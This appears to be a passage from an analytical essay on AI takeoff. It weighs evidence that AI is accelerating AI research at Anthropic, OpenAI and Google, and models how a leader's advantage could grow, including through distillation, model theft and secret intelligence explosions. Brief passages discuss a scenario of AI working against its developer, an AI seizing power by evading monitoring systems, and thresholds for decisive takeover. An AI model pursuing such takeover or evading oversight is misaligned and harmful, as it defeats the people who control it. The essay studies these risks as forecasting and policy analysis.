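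In the AI Futures Model, the equivalent parameter depends mainly on how quickly AI's research taste improves. The project now expects this improvement to be slower than it did in AI 2027, which is the main reason it also expects a slower takeoff. Nobody has yet observed AI with better research taste than the best human researchers, so the project estimates the rate of improvement from how quickly AI has passed through the range of human ability on other tasks.

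Even if r is below 1, the late phase could be fast by ordinary standards. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. They think this may be similar to the present pace of AI progress from all sources, including new chips, but the progress would start from AI that could already do all AI research.

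## Whether the acceleration has begun

The best public evidence that AI research has already sped up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR judged that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was probably improving its AI about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

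Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an eleven-week review by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. They interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

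The published case therefore rests mainly on one index, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). According to the online guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a statistical model estimates each AI's ability and each test's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the scores. This places about 300 AI models and hundreds of tests on a single scale, although few models have taken every test. To look for acceleration, analysts fit two straight lines to the scores over time and divide the later slope by the earlier one.

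| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, including the unpublished evidence | about 2 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case Anthropic's figures might be the better guide.

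### The jump in spring 2026

The argument over whether the trend has become steeper began with one model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's best scores had been rising by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it. In Anthropic's tests, it also completed two of three AI research tasks that would take a human expert more than 40 hours.

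Anthropic might have built a better model with AI's help, or simply by using more computing power. The company credited human research. The cause matters because AI's help should grow with each new model, while one large training run or one good idea raises the scores once and doesn't necessarily make the trend steeper.

Anthropic's next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was only a point above the old line. This was weak evidence for the conclusion some readers drew, that Mythos Preview had not sped up research much. Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, so it did not show how far Anthropic's best work had advanced, and Mythos Preview had little time to influence it.

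Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought it was too early to tell. By his figures, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so growth in the total sped up largely because Anthropic's share of it rose, rather than because either company was growing faster.

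Later models made it less likely that the acceleration was a one-off jump. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the documentation for a new Haiku model. METR's estimate of 1.9 times also includes models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could still see a single step at Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress.

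### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but its reasons are among the material Anthropic withheld. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Anthropic's explanation of Mythos Preview could therefore have been right in the spring even if AI was causing most of the acceleration by the autumn.

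Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project put a number on this guess in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimating that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of such a large effect by November at under 4%. In response, they moved their forecasts of fully automated AI research earlier, to 2027.

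Doubling overall progress requires much more than a doubling of researchers' productivity. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons backwards from the result. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

1. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up, she uses a range of 2 to 3.
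2. If researchers' work and experiment compute matter equally, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of the work done, so researchers need to do 4 to 9 times as much.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new speed. After several months of this, she thinks researchers might need to be about 10 times as productive.

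She means that each researcher would get ten days' work done in a day, which is worth more than having ten times the staff. With the middle values for Davidson and Houlden's equation from the previous section, making algorithms improve three times as fast takes either researchers who think nine times as fast or about 39 times as many researchers.

### Staff surveys and merged code

Staff at Anthropic report gains of about this size. In the company's surveys, the uplift they reported rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, and Cotra says informal reports now put it at about 12 times. The table applies her reasoning in reverse. It assumes that algorithms normally supply half of all progress and does not account for the growing difficulty of finding new ones.

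| Reported uplift to researchers' work | Speed of algorithmic progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 1.1 times | 1.06 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

The last row is close to METR's estimate, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly worded, and METR's earlier research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

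Respondents may also be thinking of different things. A separate survey by METR (2026) distinguishes speed uplift, the difference in how long a task takes, from value uplift, the difference in how much useful work gets done. A researcher who uses AI to make 20 charts in the time one used to take is making charts 20 times as fast, but if only two of the charts were worth having, the gain in value is much smaller. Speed uplift can also understate the benefit, for instance when AI lets someone take on more valuable tasks.

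Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added 8 times as much code a day to the company's shared codebase as before AI. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argued from this in July that coding agents alone had probably made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

His argument begins with a case in which researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each project needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. If coding became instantaneous, they could put all their time into the other work and finish twice as many projects. This would take only twice as much code, and any more would be nearly useless. Since Anthropic's staff merged 8 times as much, code must be able to replace some of the other work, perhaps because testing many ideas saves time spent deciding which to test.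 If output grew with the square root of the amount of code, 8 times as much code would make researchers about 2.8 times as productive.

The weak point is the assumption that people don't merge much low-value code. When code takes almost no effort to write, they have less reason to be selective. One commenter on Kwa's note says they can test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before. Others at METR also disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

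Even if the estimate of 2.8 for researchers is correct, research would speed up by less. If experiment compute stayed fixed and mattered as much as researchers' work, algorithms would improve about 1.7 times as fast and overall progress would be about 1.3 times as fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but said that overall progress probably would not speed up as much.

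### Longer tasks, but mainly checkable ones

METR also measures how long a task AI can complete. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR staff first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve showing how an AI's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The AI's time horizon is the task length at which its chance of success on this curve is 50%.

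*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year. The best public models now reach 27 hours.

That is extremely fast, but not much of an acceleration. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on METR's original chart as four months, or eightfold growth a year. A change from four months to 3.6 is also small enough to come from the method. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and found that the doubling time moved by up to 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves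 2.3 times too long or too short.

These results mean that the time horizons, the best-known measure of AI progress, offer little independent support for the doubled pace at Anthropic. They don't contradict it, because they come from public models and METR's assessment included unreleased ones.

Progress is also uneven across kinds of work. Developers train AI by rewarding correct answers, which is easier when a computer can check them. When METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of capability, but those measures mostly cover programming and mathematics.

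Even in programming, AI work that passes a test may not be good enough to use. In one study listed in METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed a standard benchmark's automatic checks.

These weaknesses are directly relevant to research taste, because designing a useful test is like choosing a good experiment. In both cases, it may take months to find out whether the choice was right. If AI remains poor at such choices, the acceleration could stay narrow.

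### Inside OpenAI and Google

Companies' records of their own work are less dramatic than the benchmark results. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In more detailed results published in November, its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models).

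Naam (2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that forecasters have greatly overestimated AI's usefulness in real research. He estimates that AI at OpenAI can complete tasks with 80% reliability only if they take a person no more than about 12 minutes. At Google, the limit is about 9 minutes. Extrapolating from METR's results would give the same models time horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that the real horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than such extrapolations predict.

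Naam's 12-minute figure depends heavily on the 80% requirement. OpenAI's agents came close to succeeding half the time on tasks of two to four hours, roughly 15 times as long. If some of the tasks that employees set were impossible, no AI could reach 80% on them. Naam considers this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead. Still, an agent that fails half the time needs someone to notice its failures, which limits how much research it can do alone.

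In October, Google reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its own AI research and development in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model. Google's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

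Google's leaders sounded more excited. The same month, the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) reported that Google co-founder Sergey Brin had said AI development at the company was accelerating and models were starting to help build their successors. Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in Google DeepMind's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), published on 29 November.

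Both accounts could be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI might do a large and growing share of the work while progress continues at its old speed. Kavukcuoglu also spoke six weeks later, and the laboratory may have changed its methods in the meantime. But the report is better evidence on whether progress at Google has sped up, because it draws on a measured trend, whereas Brin and Kavukcuoglu gave general impressions of products they had reason to promote.

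### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy formally defines when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress. As Cotra describes it, progress has to be at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI has to be a plausible cause. The company can meet the threshold by either observing or expecting such a speed-up.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little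 risk of catastrophe, but says Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

At the beginning of November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones.

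The change of wording therefore indicates that Anthropic expects progress to stay fast or get faster, though it adds no new measurement. Anthropic has seen the evidence it withheld from everyone else, so its expectation is informative. But a company selling shares has a commercial reason to appear ahead of its rivals and a legal reason to disclose risks early.

### A steeper line or the start of a curve

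Progress at Anthropic has probably sped up, at least on tasks with clear answers, and AI is probably a large part of the reason. This could still be a steeper gradual phase, since in a sudden phase the speed would keep rising. METR's main analysis fits one straight line to the period since October 2025, so it shows a higher speed but no further increase since then.

AI's contribution may be growing even if the overall speed-up is not. Lifland and colleagues also consider a scenario in which AI made progress 1.2 times as fast in May and 1.7 times as fast in November. If the overall speed-up was about 1.9 throughout, other causes must have contributed a factor of about 1.6 in May and only 1.1 in November. AI would then have been replacing whatever caused the acceleration in late 2025. Once those other causes had faded completely, any further growth in AI's contribution would increase the overall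 speed-up.

The present speed of progress doesn't settle whether the acceleration has begun. On the smooth toy curve from the beginning, AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 about five months before the crossover and nearly two years before the curve turns vertical. But a temporary growth spurt could reach the same speed and then level off. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

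Another half-year of scores might not be enough to show whether progress is still accelerating. If Anthropic's index kept rising at 1.9 times its old rate of 13.6 points a year, it would gain about 13 points in six months. If the multiple climbed steadily from 1.9 to 3 over the same period, the gain would be about 17 points. That 4-point difference is smaller than the amount by which Mythos Preview alone exceeded the trend.

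Nobody can yet tell from public evidence whether AI progress is in a steeper gradual phase or the first months of a sudden one. People inside the leading companies may be able to tell sooner, because they can see unreleased models and records of how much research AI is doing.

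## Whether a lead grows or shrinks as research speeds up

If research is speeding up, a company three months behind the leader could end up almost level with it or too far behind to catch up. The outcome depends on whether each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, and on whether the follower stays three months behind.

### What three months are worth

The table illustrates a hypothetical leader and a follower that goes through exactly the same stages three months later. The first doubling of capability takes six months, about as long as developers have recently needed to double the efficiency of AI software. Later doublings might stay the same length, get shorter or get longer. The ones that change match two cases discussed earlier. The shortening pattern (0.7) matches the sharp acceleration in AI 2027, and the lengthening pattern (1.2) matches the AI Futures Project's present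 median case for improvement through research taste alone.

| Length of each doubling compared with the last | Leader's advantage when the follower has completed three doublings | When it has completed five |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1.4 times as capable | 1.4 times |
| 0.7 times as long | 3.1 times | 76 times |
| 1.2 times as long | 1.24 times | 1.16 times |

If every doubling takes the same time, a three-month lead is always worth half a doubling. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the follower completes its first five in 16.6 months, and all the rest, in theory infinitely many, fit into the next 3.4 months. When the follower finishes its fifth, the leader is three months into that stretch and has completed about eleven, so its lead has grown from 1.6 doublings to about six. If each doubling takes longer than the last, the sixth takes 15 months, so a three-month lead is worth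 only about a fifth of a doubling.

The same calculation works for other values. If the first doubling takes T months, each doubling takes q times as long as the last, and the lead is L months, then a follower that has completed n doublings is behind by this many:

ln(1 − L(1 − q) / (T × qⁿ)) / ln q

In practice, something would stop the doublings, such as physical limits or a shortage of experiment compute. The leader would then stop improving, and the follower would catch up over the next three months. If each doubling were shorter than the last and progress stopped after ten, the leader's advantage would peak at 36 times, then fall to 19 times after one month and 7 times after two, and disappear after three.

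The ceiling on progress therefore affects how long a window could last. Suppose, arbitrarily, that being eight times as capable as the follower is decisive. If progress stops after seven doublings, the leader never gets that far ahead. If it stops after ten, the leader is at least eight times as capable for 2.9 months, and if it stops after twenty, for 4.5 months. Raising the ceiling further barely lengthens the window, because the follower gets through the last doublings within days.

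### How the time lead can change

Real followers don't go through the same stages at the same speed as the leader. One reason is that they may have fewer chips. This matters more once AI does the research, because chips then limit the number of researchers as well as the number of experiments. With Davidson and Houlden's middle values, the speed of progress would rise with the number of chips to the power of 0.6, so a follower with a quarter fewer chips than the leader would need nearly 20% longer for each doubling. If it started three months late, it would finish ten doublings, each shorter than the last, nearly seven months late.

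Automating research first does not lengthen the leader's time lead if the follower does the same three months later. It only widens the capability gap, as with Bostrom's cyclists. But automation might also cut off ways the follower used to learn from the leader, because human researchers publish papers and change jobs, and AI researchers do neither unless their owner wants them to. Kokotajlo's correction showed that a leader can keep its time lead during a speed-up only if it makes most of its discoveries itself and keeps them private.

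Followers currently gain a great deal from leaders. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide China's AI capabilities into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. Sources of the second part include smuggled chips, espionage, researchers who return from America, and American models, which Chinese developers use to train their own models and to help with research.

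These flows, or China's own ingenuity, seem to have made up for much of the country's shortage of chips. The United States has received about seven times as much new AI computing power as China since 2022. Davidson and Houlden's equation implies that, if chips mattered only for experiments, a developer with a seventh of the leader's chips would need about 1.8 times as long to make the same progress, and so would fall about 16 months further behind over three years. Yet Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of only seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14. The comparison is rough, partly because Chinese companies also rent chips abroad.

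### Copying models and stealing them

The most disputed of these flows is distillation, which means training a model on answers from a more capable one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how few answers this can take. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used a second OpenAI model to translate them. They then trained a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba on the resulting 10,750 examples.

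American security agencies believe that Chinese companies do this on an enormous scale. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of making distillation the core of their strategy, and say it significantly shortens development. They advise American companies to watch for suspicious accounts and, when they suspect copying, to subtly alter their models' answers to make them less useful for training.

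Others think the agencies exaggerate distillation's role. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites analysts who also credit Chinese companies' efficiency. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that when American officials accused Moonshot of copying to build its Kimi K3 model, researchers complained of a lack of evidence and pointed to the model's technical innovations. Even a leader that guards its discoveries well can do little about rivals who make their own.

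The most useful estimate comes from DeepSeek's researchers, who estimated internally that their lag behind the best American models could grow from 3–6 months to 9 months if they lost all access to distillation, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Distillation would therefore shorten their lag by three to six months. This is a second-hand report of an informal estimate, but DeepSeek's researchers had little reason to overstate their dependence on American models in private.

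Events in late 2026 are beginning to test it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its November target for releasing a new flagship model, partly because American companies had got better at blocking distillation. On 19 November, the United States also began requiring licences for Chinese companies to use large clusters of advanced American chips in other countries. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad. Because both restrictions are tightening at once, it will be hard to tell how much each contributes to any delay.

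Distillation can work quickly. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) says that two Chinese models released in October had benefited from copying GPT-6 Astra, then one of the strongest models on the market. But a follower can't start copying a model until the leader releases it, and then has to collect the model's answers and train its own model on them. If that always takes three months, the follower has the fixed three-month lag of the illustration. It would stay close during steady progress and fall far behind in a sharp acceleration, unless AI also made copying faster.

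Stealing the model itself would help more, because the thief would immediately have the leader's latest AI. In AI 2027, China steals the leading American company's model early in the takeoff. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, that China is therefore only a few months behind when the company finds signs that its AI is working against it. The company has only those months to make the AI safe.

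A theft can erase a lead, but only temporarily if the thief has fewer chips. Under the same pattern of shortening doublings, if a follower starts three months late and takes 20% longer over each one, the leader is about 110 times as capable as the follower when it completes its tenth doubling. If the follower stole the leader's model after the fourth doubling, the leader would be only about five times as capable by the tenth.

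### Renting the leader's AI

A follower might not need to copy or steal the leader's AI if it could pay to use it. The economist Parker Whitfill made this argument against the idea that self-improving AI would secure the leader's position. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A fast follower could use GPT-8 to train GPT-9. It would take the lead after spending far less, because it would not have paid to develop the intermediate models. Whitfill asked whether anyone had explained how OpenAI could prevent this, legally or technically.

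The leader could protect its lead by keeping its best models for itself and selling weaker general models, strong but narrow ones, or products made with AI. It could also limit how much each customer uses, since a competitor would need a lot of computing power to run a large workforce of AI researchers. Developers already make similar choices. For example, OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning so that competitors can't train on it.

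Even if OpenAI sold GPT-8 to everyone, it would have had the model first. A follower that rented it would have equally good AI researchers only after a delay, and would still need chips for its own experiments. So Whitfill's argument is a better explanation of how followers could stay close than of how one could overtake the leader. To overtake it, a follower would need some other advantage, such as more chips bought with the money it saved.

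On the other hand, one company may not achieve much by withholding its best model. If OpenAI stopped selling its best model, followers could rent from the second-place company, which would have good reason to sell to the customers OpenAI had given up. Followers would then be set back only to the level of the best AI that anyone else offered. In a race with several close competitors, that setback might be a few months, which would matter a great deal only if progress was already very fast.

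### Keeping an acceleration secret

A company might want to hide its speed-up as well as its methods. If others knew it was pulling ahead, competitors might race harder or try to steal its models, and its government might slow it down or take it over. The government might also want secrecy, since it would see superintelligence as a military advantage.

Secrecy would be easier if AIs did the research. Today, hundreds of people at a leading developer would notice a dramatic acceleration, and any of them could reveal it. If a small team directed thousands of AI researchers, far fewer people could leak the secret. The company could monitor everything its AIs did, erase their memory and prevent them from communicating with the outside world. It could also use AI to watch its remaining employees and limit what each knew.

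Money may not be a serious obstacle to a secret intelligence explosion. One might cost between $10 billion and $100 billion, though this is little more than a guess. Private companies have financed projects of that size, including a $54 billion natural gas project in Australia. A developer could also keep earning money from weaker models while using its best ones only for research.

The data centres would be impossible to hide, because satellites can photograph them. But they would exist before the explosion began, and a data centre running AI researchers looks much like one answering customers' questions. An outsider might notice that a company had far more computing power than its customers could be using, but couldn't be sure without knowing how much its public models required.

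Rival governments would probably find out more than the public. Only a few companies could attempt an intelligence explosion, so foreign spies would know where to look. The public has heard many exaggerated claims about AI, and might not believe an employee who warned that a company's research had suddenly become ten times faster unless the employee could produce records or examples of the AI's work. In a takeoff lasting a few months, even a convincing warning could come too late.

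A company can disclose that its research is speeding up but keep the details secret, as Anthropic did in 2026. It let METR publish its estimate of the speed-up but not most of the evidence. Anthropic's share sale also required it to tell investors about its progress, whereas a company that raised money privately could say less.

Complete secrecy therefore seems unlikely, though it is possible for a few months. Partial secrecy, where competitors know that the leader sped up but not how, is much more likely. It might preserve a lead, because knowing how the leader sped up would help competitors more than knowing that it did. But competitors could still prepare for what the leader might do.

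### The gaps at present

The leading American developers are very close in capability. In Epoch AI's data up to May 2026, OpenAI's best public model scored 159.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 156.6 for Google's and 156.2 for Anthropic's. The best scores had been rising by about 15 points a year, so OpenAI was two or three months ahead. That lead is uncertain because the margins of error are several points wide. First place had passed from Google to OpenAI in December, back to Google in February and to OpenAI again in March.

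China was about four months behind on the same index in August 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives the same figure, from a Mozilla report. But if that figure was right, a Chinese developer should by then have matched Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, and none seemed to have done so.

The index may understate the gap, partly because developers know which tests people will use to compare their models. In DeepSeek's own comparison, on tests it chose, its V4 model looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, used a different set of tests, including some that no developer could have seen, and put V4 eight months behind.

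OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat V4 by only 81% to 74% on a well-known programming test, but by 78% to 44% on an unpublished one. By CAISI's overall measure, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time at a task that V4 completes half the time.

DeepSeek said in its technical paper that V4 trailed the best models by about three to six months, a larger gap than its test results suggested, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The article adds that the gap may be widening because American companies are using AI to develop their next models faster.

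Mowshowitz gave another reason for caution in *On Kimi K3*, where he estimated that Moonshot's July model was at least four months behind, and probably six. He thought it did better on tests than in practical work. Its published scores came from letting it think for as long as it could, typically much longer than the American models did in similar tests.

A gap in months is also hard to measure because new models arrive in jumps, so a tiny difference in score can change the answer by months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148.2 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's GPT-5 had passed that level in August 2025, so the lag was between five and six months. If Kimi had scored one point lower, OpenAI's o3 would have matched it in April 2025, and the lag would have been more than nine months.

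Measures of a lead that leave out time can be even more misleading. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) describes a Stanford University report that called the gap "effectively closed" because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.5 scored only about 4% higher than the best Chinese model released that April, but Google had reached that Chinese model's level five months earlier.

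The gap also varies with the kind of work. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes tests of hacking skills by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025, the gap had mostly been six to ten months. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the newest American models. A follower could be close in general ability and still far behind in a skill that mattered militarily.

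For AI in general, Epoch estimates that open-weight models were four months, or 8 points, behind closed ones on average in the first part of 2026. This is largely the gap between the two countries, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Eight points in four months is a rate of 24 points a year, much faster than the longer trend of about 15. The irregular timing of new models may explain some of the difference. But the faster rate also fits Mowshowitz's observation that the lag is now fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now".

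All these comparisons use models that developers have released or let others test. The gap between a developer's released and internal models is harder to measure, but Anthropic's models allowed a rough estimate in April 2026. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not make generally available, was about 4.5 points ahead of the generally available Opus 4.7. That was about four months of progress at Anthropic's earlier rate. The true gap may have been larger, because Anthropic could have had a better model by then. Chinese developers presumably have unreleased models too, so it would be wrong to add the full four months to America's lead over China.

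### What these gaps could become

The table applies the earlier illustration to leads of different lengths. It compares leader and follower when the leader completes its tenth doubling. The last column assumes that doublings get shorter and stop after the tenth, and again treats an eightfold advantage as decisive.

| Lead | Steady doublings | Each takes 1.2 times as long | Each takes 0.7 times as long | Time at least eight times ahead |
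|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months (closest American rivals) | 1.3 times | 1.04 times | 19 times | 6 weeks |
| 4 months (China on Epoch's index, or released models behind internal ones) | 1.6 times | 1.09 times | 58 times | 4 months |
| 8 months (China by CAISI's estimate) | 2.5 times | 1.2 times | 200 times | 10 months |
| 9 months (DeepSeek's estimate if copying stopped) | 2.8 times | 1.2 times | 240 times | 12 months |

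If doubling times stay constant or lengthen, none of today's gaps comes close to an eightfold advantage. If doubling times shorten as quickly as in AI 2027, every gap exceeds eightfold, including the two months between American rivals. The size of the advantage therefore depends much more on how fast progress accelerates than on whether China is four or eight months behind.

How long the advantage lasts depends largely on the length of the lead. A company two months ahead of its nearest competitor would keep its advantage for about six weeks, while a country eight months ahead would keep it for most of a year. These figures assume that followers speed up as much as the leader did. China, with far fewer chips, would probably take longer to catch up, unless it stole the leader's model.

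If the United States were most of a year ahead of China, several American companies might still be within a few months of one another. The country's long window would then contain a series of much shorter ones for individual companies. No single actor could use the whole window unless the companies merged or the government took control of them.

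## Whether AI already in wide use raises the bar

The gaps discussed so far are between one developer's AI and another's. A leading developer that wanted to settle the world's future would also have to overcome governments, armies, banks and power companies, which would have strong AI too after a long gradual phase. The bar is how capable the leader's AI must be to overcome the rest of the world at a given date.

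Hacking is a simple example of how AI in wide use can raise the bar for decisive action. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding software flaws, language models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). If one group had owned the later models in early 2025, it could have attacked software that no comparable AI had checked. By late 2026, the owners of that software could check it with such models.

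Nobody knows how large an advantage an AI would need for decisive action. A commenter on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* suggests an upper limit of half of world output, since an AI that controlled more than that could probably win by ordinary military force. Another commenter distinguishes a broad advantage across many capabilities from a tall one, which is overwhelming in a single important capability. Wide use of AI makes everyone more capable, so it should make a broad advantage harder to get. It helps against a tall advantage only if defenders have strengthened their defenses against that capability.

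### How diffusion can protect

Defenders with strong AI can find and repair flaws in their software before attackers get similar AI, and those flaws stay repaired however capable later attackers are. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a possible future in which organisations use AI to patch all the software they run, including other companies' products, without waiting for the vendor.

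Wide use of AI also makes rivals richer. If AI doubles everyone's output before the late speed-up, a leader that needs half of the world's output needs twice as much output as before. Governments can spend part of their new income on military AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper, recommends strengthening this protection against a dominant leader by spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties.

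Better monitoring makes secret attacks harder. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. An AI trying to seize power would have to evade many such systems at once, though it would presumably be more careful than an ordinary fraudster.

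Institutions can also learn from smaller shocks. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that Britain's AI Security Institute had seen, and governments issued warnings. Anthropic had given about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview. Eight weeks later, it added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A takeoff without a gradual phase would not give institutions this practice. But they learn mostly about the threat they have just seen, and faster software updates would help little against a new biological weapon.

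### A head start for defenders

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme, is the best test so far of whether defenders can repair flaws before attackers exploit them. It is a staged release, in which a developer gives a dangerous model to selected defenders before attackers can get anything similar. In roughly the first six weeks, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic concluded that the limit on software security was now checking and repairing flaws rather than finding them.

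Anthropic also searched open-source software, which anyone can reuse and which volunteers often maintain. The table compares Anthropic's public count in May, recorded on the security mailing list Openwall (2026), with the November count from Anthropic (2026).

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a fix | 97 | 629 |
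| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been fixed doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still unfixed tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. By November, Anthropic's models had found nearly 38,000 possible flaws. Outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those.

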